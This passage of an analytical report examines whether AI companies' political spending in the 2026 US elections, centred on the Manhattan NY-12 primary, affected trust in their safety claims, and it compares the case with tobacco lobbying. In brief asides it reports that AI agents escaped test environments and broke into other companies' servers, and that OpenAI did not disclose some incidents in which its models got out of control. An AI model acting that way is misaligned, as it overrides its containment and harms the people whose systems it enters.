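People who trust AI companies less are more likely to support slowing AI, presumably because they don't expect companies to restrain themselves and want someone else to do it. But the effect is small, and campaign money could easily reduce trust in government too, since most Americans already regard special interest money as corrupt. If trust in both fell by one standard deviation, support for slowing AI would barely change (0.14 − 0.16 = −0.02), and support for bans would fall. People would then think that companies need controlling but that politicians are too compromised to do it.

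Perceived risk matters most. If people stop believing an AI company's warnings and conclude that AI is less dangerous, they will probably want less regulation. For every standard deviation of lost trust in companies, a fall of only 0.29 in perceived risk (0.14 ÷ 0.49) would cancel the gain in support for slowing AI. But someone who stops believing Anthropic may still listen to independent scientists or to a relative who has lost a job. Lost trust would probably strengthen demand for safety laws slightly if it were limited to companies, and weaken it if it spread to government or to belief in the risks.

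These estimates compare different people at one moment and don't follow anyone whose trust changed, so they are only a guide to the likely direction. The survey questions were also about slowing and banning AI, whereas the two networks argue over preemption and how strong reporting duties and penalties should be. A person who distrusts companies may care a lot about inspections and very little about a ban.

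Demand for AI regulation was already so high before the spending that it had little room to grow. In a September 2025 Gallup poll, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. How much voters care about the issue could still change. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in NBC's midterm exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined the two subjects, so that figure includes both voters angry about a nearby data center and voters who want outside safety tests of AI models.

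## The 2026 elections as a test

The polls asked about hypothetical candidates backed by AI money, but voters in New York's 12th congressional district had an actual one on the ballot. By June 2026, that money had become one of the main subjects of the campaign.

### The Manhattan primary

Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman, entered the Democratic primary in October 2025 to succeed retiring Representative Jerry Nadler. The Manhattan district is so Democratic that the primary winner is almost certain to win the seat. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future made him its main target. It had spent $1.1 million attacking him by February 19, before Public First's Democratic arm entered the race with $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

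Shortly before the vote, Newsday (2026) put spending against Bores at $7.6 million and support for him from groups partly funded by Anthropic at more than $10 million. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, had pledged about $3.5 million more. Larsen said he got involved because of threats from OpenAI's side to make examples of candidates.

Bores's opponents used the support against him. Jack Schlossberg, a Kennedy heir who was also running, told him, "You're in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic." Bores answered that the fight was between two ideologies, one of which wanted to regulate the powerful. Brad Carson of Public First objected that his side had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave anything. Schlossberg was inviting voters to see a safety advocate as speaking for a company, and if political money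 damages a safety message, this is how it would do so. Bores's rivals evidently expected the charge to work, but nobody has shown that voters believed it.

On June 23, Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, beat Bores 39.04% to 35.01% in a nearly complete count, according to PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026). Schlossberg came third with 10.79%. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on building data centers, yet no AI group spent heavily for or against him by name. In his victory speech, he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them on protecting children, City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) reported.

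Together, the two sponsors of the RAISE Act won 74% of the vote. Supporting an AI safety law evidently did neither candidate much harm, though the result doesn't show that voters favored such laws. Because both had sponsored the act, voters who cared about AI safety had no obvious reason to prefer Bores.

### Why the published totals differ

Reports of the AI money in this race range from $21 million to $29 million, mostly because they count different groups. The figure for spending against Bores is fairly settled at about $8.1 million, all from Think Big, the Democratic arm of Leading the Future. Spending on his behalf is less certain. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gives roughly $13 million for Public First alone. Sledge gives $21.3 million for the two networks together, which implies the same amount for Public First. Stan gives about $15 million for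 Public First.

Dream NYC, a separate super PAC that got most of its early money from an Anthropic employee, may have spent the missing $2 million. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* put its spending at $581,549 a few weeks before the vote, so it would have had to more than triple that. This is possible, since Public First's arm quadrupled its spending in the same weeks. Late filings could also explain the gap.

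The larger totals follow by addition.

| Spending | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, against Bores | $8.1M | $8.1M |
| Groups with Anthropic ties, for Bores | about $15M | about $23M |
| Larsen's super PAC, for Bores | $3.3M | about $26M |
| Nuestro PAC, against Lasher | about $3M | about $29M |

The second row matches the $23 million that WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) gives for groups tied to the two companies. The third row is close to the $27 million in Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026), which rounds the support for Bores up to $19 million. WYSU's widest figure, more than $29 million from all AI and tech groups, may correspond to the last row, but WYSU doesn't list the groups it counted. Nuestro PAC says it represents Latino interests. City & State traced some of its money to a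 fund of Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and suspected a link to the AI fight (*A cheat sheet to super PACs in the 2026 New York primaries*, 2026).

The AI totals do not include the $10 million that Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent to elect Lasher, his former aide. With that included, outside groups spent about $21 million to Bores's advantage and at most $18 million to Lasher's, and Bores lost by four points.

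### What each camp made of it

Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores but said little when he lost. Asked about the result, Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who want a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that favors AI safeguards, took the muted response as a sign that Leading the Future knew it had not caused the loss. He said Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning.

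Some backlash is plausible, and WYSU also judged that the ads mainly raised Bores's profile. But Public First was spending even more to praise him in the same months, and little-known candidates often gain support as voters learn their names. We can't tell from Bores's rise which of these caused it.

Before the vote, Carson had called Lasher "very good on AI issues too" and said, "We win either way." NOTUS nonetheless called the defeat a disappointment for Public First and one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive race. City & State listed OpenAI among the night's winners, though the company itself had given Leading the Future nothing. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that both sides had failed, because Leading the Future had not kept a supporter of regulation out of Congress and Public First could not claim to have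 elected a champion of it.

Kovacevich also thought the spending was partly a message to other politicians, and Molly White of the Citation Needed tracker told WYSU much the same. On that view, Leading the Future wanted legislators elsewhere to hesitate before writing a bill like Bores's. On the same day, Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had campaigned against AI super PAC money, won a state Senate race in Utah after the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. His win is weak evidence that the threat failed, because legislators who quietly decided not to sponsor a bill would not show up in election results.

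### From primaries to safe seats

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries nationwide, by Sledge's count, 42% of it on the Bores race. In Transformer's spring snapshot of leading races, AI-backed candidates had won five of the six contests already decided, not counting New York. The exception was Jesse Jackson Jr., whom Think Big supported in Illinois.

The networks' win record is weak evidence of what their money did, because they often backed people who were likely to win anyway. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) sorts 171 contests with AI or crypto money by how close they were. In 105 of them, the outcome was never in doubt. Those contests took only 18% of the money, and White thinks the groups spent there to reward loyalty and inflate their win rates. One beneficiary was Ritchie Torres, a New York congressman in a fairly uncompetitive primary. *These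 are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) lists him as the only Democrat with more than $1 million from pro-industry groups.

After the primaries the networks moved further in this direction. They spent about $64 million over the whole cycle, only about $13 million of it after the primaries. Leading the Future spent about $10 million of the $13 million, mostly in safe seats, according to Stan. In October OpenAI's Sam Altman called AI money in politics a failure.

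South Carolina was the main exception. Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. (Other counts are $4.1 million and $4.5 million, probably because they stop at different dates or include different committees.) Andrews had nicknamed Graham "Data Center Darline". Rouhandeh writes that the industry spent so much on Graham because it was desperate to keep its allies, not because she was an outstanding champion of AI.

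### The record in competitive races

The fairest comparison leaves out the safe seats and judges both networks by the same rule. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists the twelve competitive November races with AI or crypto money that had a winner by the morning after the election. The two networks had spent money in five of them. The table also includes the Manhattan primary.

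| Contest | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York House 12, primary | $8.1M against Bores (D) | $15M for Bores (D) | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8M for Graham (R) | none | Graham lost |
| North Carolina House 1 | $0.5M for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | none | Nominated, then lost |
| Alabama House 2 | none | $1.0M for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Nominated, then lost |
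| Colorado House 8 | none | $0.6M against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | none | $0.3M for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Ricketts won |

Leading the Future got the final result it wanted in one of its three races, and Public First in two of its four. But about 60% of the money Leading the Future spent on these races went to the winning side, compared with 5% of Public First's. The Manhattan race accounts for nearly all of that difference. In the other races, Leading the Future lost both of its contests and Public First won two of its three.

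These counts are too small to rank the networks. Someone who picked candidates by coin toss would back one winner or none in three races half the time. Four more House races were still undecided on November 4, including Montana's 1st District, where Leading the Future had spent $590,428 supporting the Republican Aaron Flint. A Flint win would give Leading the Future two wins in four races.

The groups' success rates depend on the scoring rule. The tracker behind Citation Needed's *Elections* counts a goal as achieved when a supported candidate wins or an opposed one loses, so it counts Bores's defeat as a success for Leading the Future. But the network says it cares about policy, and the winner co-sponsored the same law. If that race is scored by policy instead, Leading the Future falls to none out of three and Public First rises to three out of four.

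The table also omits several crowded primaries because no published polling shows how close they were. Adding those with known results would improve Leading the Future's record to five wins out of eight. In Illinois, Melissa Bean won and Jackson lost, and The Texas Tribune names three of the group's Republicans who won nominations in Texas. Adding Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, would give Public First three out of five. Outside money has its best chance of making a difference in open primaries for safe seats, where voters know little about the candidates and can't rely on party labels. American Mission paid for nearly half of all the primary advertising on behalf of Chris Gober, one of its Texas winners, but it is unknown whether Gober would have won without it.

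Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, did worse than either network. It spent about $2 million on Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas, and all four lost.

### What the ads were about

For an election to test belief in safety claims, voters would need to hear such a claim, know which company was behind it, and choose between candidates based on whether they believed it. Most of the contests fail the first condition because, as Koltai found in the online ads, the networks mostly promoted their candidates on other subjects. An American Mission television ad for Jessica Steinmann, another of its Texas winners, promised support for law enforcement, a more affordable life and the advance of "American innovation". Voters learned nothing about AI companies from that ad, so liking it was not an endorsement of them.

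The Manhattan race came closer to being a test. In an early ad against Bores, Think Big argued that laws like the RAISE Act would produce a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" and crush innovation. This was a policy claim, although it was made under a name few voters would connect with OpenAI's president. Dream NYC then ran an ad exposing Think Big's donors, so voters could hear the claim and learn who was paying for it, much as in the disclosure experiments. But both leading candidates, Bores and Lasher, had sponsored the RAISE Act, so thinking the law reckless gave voters no reason to prefer one over the other.

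In Kansas, Alliance for a Better Future did run an ad about AI. It praised the technology and warned that politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". The candidate the group supported, Roger Marshall, lost his Senate seat, but the group had spent only $81,000, too little to attribute much of the result to the ad.

Even a viewer who knew the sponsor could easily have mistaken what a vote would mean for AI policy. Public First's Republican arm spent about $234,000 on Alex Mealer, a House candidate in Texas. Mealer told The Texas Tribune that she wanted clear, uniform national rules and hoped to help write President Trump's AI framework into law. That framework calls for Congress to override state AI laws deemed too burdensome, the kind of preemption Public First opposes.

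### Other explanations for the results

The most obvious alternative to AI money as an explanation for the results is the national swing. Democrats won control of Congress, and Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, describes a sweeping win. Democrats took eleven of the twelve competitive races on White's list, so guessing "Democrat" every time would have predicted every result except Nebraska's, without any knowledge of the AI networks.

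Outside Manhattan, the AI groups' spending leaned Republican. White counts $50.2 million of AI super PAC money that benefited Democrats and $28.8 million that benefited Republicans, but without the roughly $27 million spent in the Bores race, the Democratic total falls to about $23 million. The candidates the industry backed did worse partly because so many of them were Republicans in a year that swung toward Democrats.

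Close races without AI super PAC money give a rough comparison. Citation Needed's list includes two Republican congressmen in such races, Zach Nunn of Iowa and Mike Lawler of New York, whose only AI industry money was direct donations from companies and executives. Both lost. Two races are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that Republicans in close contests were losing with or without the super PACs' support.

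Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the day of the 2026 midterms, according to Stan. Ballot measures carry no party label or candidate's name, so the national swing can't by itself explain such a lopsided result. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concludes that opposition to data centers helped shape key races.

Still, people may vote against a data center because of its demand for water and electricity while believing every assurance that Anthropic or OpenAI gives about its models. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized, so the 41 contests may not represent the whole country. In Utah's primaries, Republican congressman Blake Moore beat a challenger who had made a huge proposed data center a central issue. Moore had defended such projects on national security grounds while calling for local control over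 water.

The data center issue is also hard to separate from party. Newsweek scores members of Congress from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster), and on data centers Republicans average 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. A vote against Graham could reflect opposition to data centers or a wish for a Democratic Senate.

Candidates also differ in ways unrelated to AI. Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and Bloomberg, all of whom Lasher had worked for, endorsed him, and Rogelberg writes that he was expected to win. The candidates' views on Israel were a key focus in the country's most heavily Jewish district, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey that Rogelberg cites, although no other issue had gained as much importance. The NBC exit poll suggests AI played a much bigger role,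 but it asked about AI directly, which tends to produce higher figures than including it in a long list.

Finally, the networks didn't choose their candidates at random. Backing favorites makes spending look more effective than it is, while spending to rescue an ally in trouble, as Leading the Future seems to have done in South Carolina, makes it look less effective because the ally was already likely to lose. The networks did both in 2026, and the results don't show which bias was larger.

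### What a stronger test would compare

A better use of election results would be to compare how AI-backed candidates and similar candidates without AI money performed relative to forecasts. Suppose that forecast errors in close races have a standard deviation of about 6 points and that AI money shifts the margin by 2 points. With *n* races in each group, the standard error of the difference is 6 × √(2/*n*). An 80% chance of detecting the shift requires a standard error of about 0.71, and so about 141 races with AI money and 141 without. White found only 44 competitive contests, including primaries, with any AI or crypto money.

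The comparison therefore has to be made within a race. A campaign group could send mail that names an ad's AI donors to a random half of the precincts in a district and send the other half the same mail without the names. Official precinct counts would show any effect on votes. But vote totals, like Tesla's sales, don't measure whether people believe a company's safety claims, so researchers would also need to survey residents of both halves about whether they believed a particular warning or assurance from that company.

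A cheaper test, which needed no cooperation from a campaign, was possible in Manhattan. Pollsters could have interviewed the same people before February and after June in the 12th District and in the neighboring 10th, where City & State's list of super PACs shows no AI group. If belief in Anthropic's warnings had fallen more in the 12th, the spending would have been a likely cause. New York television reaches both districts, so the comparison would mainly have measured the effect of mail, texts and online ads, along with whatever people heard from the candidates.

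## How staff, customers, donors and officials reacted

Few voters in 2026 knew who was paying for the ads they saw. People who work for AI companies, use their products, fund the same campaigns or write the rules often knew more, and some acted on what they knew and gave something up to do so. Their conduct is better evidence than a poll answer, as long as it is clear what they were objecting to. For example, a researcher who donates to defeat candidates his employer's president supports may still believe everything the company says about its models.

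### Greg Brockman's second gift

Leading the Future told The New York Times in February 2026 that Greg and Anna Brockman would follow their first $25 million with another $25 million by the end of March. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reports that they gave no more money in the first or second quarter.

OpenAI staff complained to the global affairs team about the company's links to the super PAC Leading the Future and about some of the company's own policy positions, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. One of those positions was support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. At a tense meeting in May, employees pressed Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs, to explain how OpenAI and Leading the Future were connected.

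OpenAI responded on June 1 in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), saying that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity. "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI," it added. Ten days later Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible that Leading the Future "keeps reflecting on the company" and that he had no plans to give more "at this time". The message became public only at the end of September.

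*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits the staff, while Guardrails Alliance credits pressure from inside and outside the company. The money was already late when employees confronted Lehane in May, so that confrontation can't explain the first missed deadline, though earlier complaints might. Brockman also said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions.

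Cancelling a gift saves the donor money, so it is weak evidence that Brockman changed his mind, but it does show that he thought his personal donation was hurting OpenAI. His own colleagues were treating the gift as the company's position, though there are good reasons not to. Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability, which campaigns for disclosure of corporate political spending, thinks boards should plan for this reaction whenever an executive's politics overlap with the company's regulatory interests.

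### Employees who paid for the other side

In July, news broke that seven OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, which favors tighter safety rules and was set up partly to counter Leading the Future. Fearn (2026) reports in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that $200,000 of it came from one research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe. He had spent four years on strategies to reduce AI's harm to society and said this research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable.

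Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, compared political donations by staff at three companies from January 2025 to June 2026. The table covers donations to Alex Bores, to groups that supported him or stricter rules, and to Scott Wiener, a congressional candidate in San Francisco whose California AI safety bill OpenAI's leaders had opposed. It leaves out Dario Amodei's own $1 million.

| Employees of | To Bores | To Wiener | To super PACs favoring stricter rules |
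|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $254,000 (45 people) | $200,000 (34 people) | about $3 million (6 people) |
| OpenAI | $86,000 (16 people) | $93,000 (17 people) | $405,000 (2 people) |
| Google DeepMind | not reported | $19,000 (4 people) | $250,000 (1 person) |

Anthropic's staff gave to the same side as their chief executive, while OpenAI's staff gave to the side their president opposed. The OpenAI gifts are stronger evidence of sincerity, because an Anthropic researcher who supports Bores may be sincere, loyal or both. An OpenAI researcher who supports him is giving money to promote rules that OpenAI's president was spending millions to prevent, and probably owns shares that those rules could make less valuable. If warnings about AI were only a way for companies to make money, these OpenAI donors would have little reason to support the warnings with their own money.

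The donors aren't fully independent witnesses. Safety researchers would gain influence and jobs if the law required more safety research, and many share ideas across companies. The donors are also few. Zhao Li, a New York University scholar who studies corporate politics, describes them as people with strong opinions, money to give and, presumably, job security. Others may agree with them but feel less secure in their jobs. On October 1, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) interprets the firings as a sign that the company will tolerate only limited dissent.

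Sneha Revanur, who runs the advocacy group Encode, told Fearn that the people with the best view of the risks were worried. She also said, in OpenAI's favor, that its employees evidently feel free to oppose their leaders in public. Neither point implies that the donors think OpenAI lies about its models. Cerón Uribe complained that voluntary effort is not enough without law. His complaint weakens assurances that depend on the public trusting a company's good intentions, but he would presumably say the same of any AI company.

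### A dispute about candor

One argument did concern OpenAI's honesty about its ties to the super PAC Leading the Future. OpenAI wrote on June 1 that it neither directs the group nor has any visibility into its operations. In a May text message seen by Transformer, Nathan Leamer, head of the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, listed OpenAI as one of four entities funding his project. He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that it and its affiliates had never received money from OpenAI. OpenAI denied any involvement with Build American AI and said that Lehane had been consulted when the super PAC was starting but had no current role.

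Federal filings support OpenAI's denial about money, at least for the super PACs, since they name Brockman and not the company. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, its president. It is harder to excuse OpenAI for leaving out Lehane's early role in a statement meant to explain the relationship. OpenAI also condemned astroturfing, or disguising paid campaigns as grassroots ones, and days later Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor had run several anonymous accounts on X.

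None of this concerned the safety of a model. The employees closest to the matter don't seem to have concluded that a company evasive about its politics would be evasive elsewhere, though that may be a reasonable inference. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, welcomed the statement and said he disliked a lot of what he had heard about Leading the Future. He accepted the company's account, but also gave $5,000 to Guardrails Alliance to oppose the politics of the company's president.

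OpenAI also changed its policies, as staff had wanted. It dropped its support for the Illinois liability bill and endorsed a stronger one, and later backed a California bill on independent audits. By September, Lehane (2026) was calling for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Employees told Curi that they had helped cause the change, while an OpenAI spokesperson attributed it mainly to how fast the company's own technology was advancing, and both could be true. An OpenAI investor also told Curi that AI chief executives must embrace regulation to keep their best researchers, who are scarce enough to have unusual power over their employers.

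### The boycott of ChatGPT

The Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports Donald Trump, and were its largest donors in 2025. In response, a campaign called QuitGPT asked people to cancel ChatGPT. By June 2026 it claimed 700,000 pledges, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026).

In October, Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese digest of an interview with OpenAI's chief executive, put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 1.2 billion. If every boycott pledge came from a different active user who then left, ChatGPT would have lost about 0.06% of its weekly users. The organizers counted the pledges themselves, and people who pledged may not have cancelled. But a company can grow quickly and still lose customers over politics, as Tesla did in its best sales year. Measuring ChatGPT's loss would take a study like the one on Tesla.

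*OpenAI's president is a Trump mega-donor*, a news article from early 2026, reports that interest in the gift revived after Alex Pretti's death in Minneapolis, where federal officers had shot two people during an immigration crackdown. Anger over the shootings has little to do with AI. Like the drivers who avoided Tesla, these users refused to enrich someone who had helped a president they opposed.

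QuitGPT's organizers then targeted Leading the Future itself with a campaign called *Bleeding the Future*, which has brought together more than 50 groups to ask politicians to reject the super PAC. The campaign calls the super PAC a creation of "ChatGPT & Palantir" because its backers include Brockman and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. This treats the donors' companies as the donors. The campaign also accuses them of wanting legal immunity in case their AI kills hundreds or thousands of people, which assumes that AI could be that dangerous. The boycotters distrust OpenAI but agree with its most serious warnings, so people can lose trust in an AI company and still believe that AI is dangerous.

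### Altman's verdict and the donors' regrets

Sam Altman told Politico in early October that the spending was clearly not working, according to the page title of InoSMI's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), a Russian translation of Politico's report. As Huxiu summarizes the interview, Altman thought that spending heavily on politics would not make the public feel better about AI, that many people in the industry were not listening, and that the industry had damaged public trust. He had stopped giving to candidates himself. His past donations were small, including $7,000 to Mark Warner, a Democratic senator who introduced an AI safety bill.

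Altman's view deserves some weight because he sees how customers, officials and recruits react to OpenAI. But his company was trying to distance itself from its president's super PAC at the time, so it was convenient for him to call the strategy a failure. He was also talking about how people feel about AI in general, not whether they believe a particular statement.

In the same interview, Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had not disclosed some incidents in which its models got out of control. He also said the company had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model failed an internal alignment evaluation. Both facts matter far more than the Brockmans' donations in deciding whether to believe that an OpenAI product is safe. The undisclosed incidents are a good reason to doubt the company's assurances, while its decision to hold back a model makes them easier to believe because it went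 against OpenAI's commercial interest.

Ron Conway, the investor who had given the network $500,000, also regretted ever giving, his colleague Jay Carney told Politico in October. Leading the Future's filings showed no new donations from July to September, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). By the end of October, *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (Cedar News, 2026) described the group, once touted as a "death star" for anti-AI candidates, as flickering out.

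Hashim and Irwin blame partisanship, arguing that the network courted donors from both parties and then alienated some with partisan moves, as crypto's Fairshake had done. This explanation fits Conway, a major Democratic donor, and has nothing to do with whether AI companies tell the truth. They also argue that Leading the Future misjudged the public mood after a summer in which AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into other companies' servers. Those incidents would have made the companies' assurances less credible even without any election spending.

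Some donors continued to fund AI politics. In the same weeks, Guardrails Alliance announced $1.65 million in new donations, and a new safety group, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending. Money was moving toward the side that voters agreed with, as one would expect if the donors cared about winning.

### The capture charge against Anthropic

Anthropic's critics question its motives more than the side it takes. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, responded to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote about being afraid of what AI was becoming. Sacks dismissed the warning as self-serving, accusing the company on X of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

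Altman made a similar charge in his Politico interview. He said it would be unacceptable for one San Francisco lab to control the technology and hand out its benefits, and he opposed licensing for models a generation or two behind the best. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic still differ on regulation. Altman sells a rival product, so his account of Anthropic's motives deserves as much skepticism as Anthropic's own account of them.

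Amodei replied to Sacks that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company had supported exempting smaller developers from California's AI transparency law. The exemption spares startups the cost of complying, so this is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush them, but it doesn't address the claim that Anthropic wants rules that suit it better than its large competitors. When Anthropic announced its first gift to Public First Action in February 2026, it argued that effective rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. That argument does address the claim about large competitors, but only for rules that actually bind Anthropic.

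The charge that Anthropic uses safety laws against its main rival looks weaker than it did in 2025, because OpenAI has changed its policy. By the summer OpenAI was presenting the California law, New York's RAISE Act and the stronger Illinois bill as a possible standard for federal rules, which would be odd if they had been written to hurt it. It might have done so reluctantly, since sources close to the companies told Curi that executives now see some regulation as inevitable and concentrate on shaping it. Whether the laws benefit large developers at the expense of smaller ones and their investors is still an open question. A group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed both the New York and Illinois bills.

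Anthropic's ban on using its gifts in elections addresses the accusation that the company is buying politicians, but not the charge of regulatory capture. Capture happens through policy work and public persuasion, which the gifts pay for.

The ban also did little to change how people described the gifts. Bores's rivals in the Manhattan primary tied him to the company anyway. Anthropic gave again in July, after Bores had lost. In October Hashim and Irwin still called Public First "the Anthropic-backed safety vehicle" when they reported its $3 million gift to a super PAC supporting Wiener. The personal gifts from Amodei and his staff are another reason to apply the label to that super PAC.

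### Dissent inside Anthropic

Anthropic's staff have not been uniformly supportive, but their best-known dissent concerned safety practices. In September 2026 a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and publicly attacked those practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns. They did so even though Anthropic's staff and chief executive were funding the same campaigns. By contrast, Brockman's critics at OpenAI mostly did not challenge the company's safety assurances when they objected to his donations. Whether employees agree with their employer's politics evidently does not determine whether they trust its safety work.

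Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, and $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, points out that Brown's few earlier donations did not go to Republicans, and that the change coincided with Anthropic's efforts to win over the Trump administration. If Shultz is right, the gifts were a way to gain goodwill and are not evidence of the company's beliefs on AI risk. The same suspicion applies to the Brockmans' gift to MAGA Inc., which was a hundred times as large as Brown's to the Senate fund.

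Anthropic's most public dispute with a customer was with the Pentagon, over the company's limits on military use of Claude, not over campaign spending. Researchers' own views on what the company should accept made a settlement harder. If a customer leaves because a company won't relax its safeguards, that is, if anything, evidence that the safeguards are real.

### What officials objected to

Policymakers had a different complaint, telling Curi that AI companies were inconsistent and would oppose a proposal at one point and support it at another. One source close to the administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed, calling the company an incredible partner. None of them mentioned campaign money. OpenAI's reversals pleased its staff but seem to have weakened its standing in Washington somewhat, because a company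 that changes its position under internal pressure is harder to bargain with.

Politicians who attacked the election spending, such as Micah Lasher in Manhattan and Doug Fiefia in Utah, mostly objected to the influence it might buy. A legislator who rejects a company's advice on what the law should be can still believe what it says a model can do.

The closest evidence that the spending got in the way of a conversation about policy is a remark by Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher at OpenAI. Jain was glad of the June statement because "we can now show congressional staff this blogpost". Presumably some staff had mistaken Leading the Future's positions for OpenAI's, or Jain expected them to, which would make them discount OpenAI's policy claims. Jain did not suggest that anyone had stopped believing a warning or an assurance.

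Officials depend less on a company's word than voters do. In October the administration's Super Intelligence Force commissioned its own report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and began work on a system for reporting incidents. Officials with independent evidence have less reason to care about a company's political spending. Sacks did dismiss an AI company's warning because of its motives, but that was four months before Anthropic gave anything to Public First Action, so election money cannot have been his reason.

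## Tobacco companies: campaign money and the offer to be regulated

By the 2026 midterms the AI networks had existed for little more than a year, whereas tobacco companies had funded American political campaigns for decades. During those decades the tobacco companies also told teenagers not to smoke and asked Congress to regulate the industry. Lawsuits forced their internal papers into public archives, so researchers can compare what a tobacco company told the public with what it was trying to get. Nobody can yet do this for an AI company.

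### Donations and votes

Monardi and Glantz (1998), in *Are tobacco industry campaign contributions influencing state legislative behavior?*, compared the industry's donations to state legislators with a score for each legislator's position on tobacco control. Legislators who took more money had more pro-industry scores, after controlling for party, majority status and leadership posts. In California, the link held after also controlling for constituents' views.

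Companies tend to give to people who already agree with them, which makes it hard to tell whether money changes policy. Monardi and Glantz estimated the effect of money on policy and the effect of policy on money at the same time, and found both. Their method requires something that changes donations without otherwise changing policy, which is hard to find. The scores are also a weakness because they came from a survey of people who worked on tobacco issues in each state, and respondents who knew that a legislator took tobacco money may have given that legislator a lower score because of it.

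Luke and Krauss (2004), in *Where there's smoke there's money*, instead examined the recorded votes of 527 members of Congress on 49 tobacco-related bills from 1997 to 2000. They added up what each member had received from 17 tobacco PACs since 1993. The total was $6.8 million, or about $13,000 a member. Republicans voted the industry's way 73% of the time and Democrats 23%. Members who received more tobacco money voted with the industry more often, even after allowing for party, state and local tobacco farming. Each extra $10,000 was associated with a 9.8% higher likelihood of a pro-tobacco vote among Democrats and 3.5% among Republicans.

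Even if those figures are percentage points, money explains much less than party does. The average Democratic senator received $6,057, which would account for about 6 points, while the parties differed by 50. The study also can't show that the donations came before the votes, because its donation totals run to 2000 and include gifts made after some of the votes.

Wright (2004) disagreed after examining two decades of votes in *Campaign Contributions and Congressional Voting on Tobacco Policy, 1980–2000*. He found that members' general views on business and regulation explained the industry's success better than its donations did. Donations clearly influenced votes only on farm questions, and had little influence on votes about cigarette taxes or regulation. If donations from AI companies work the same way, they should matter more for details that few voters follow, such as the size of a penalty,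 than for a well-publicized vote on overriding state laws.

Tobacco companies' contributions in California fit the idea that companies give to politicians who already agree with them. According to *Turning the Tide*, a study of tobacco money in the state, the companies had since 1991 favored whichever party was in power. But in 1997 and 1998 they gave 81% of their contributions to Republicans, although Democrats controlled both houses. Companies that simply wanted to buy votes would have kept favoring the majority.

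### Philip Morris asks for regulation

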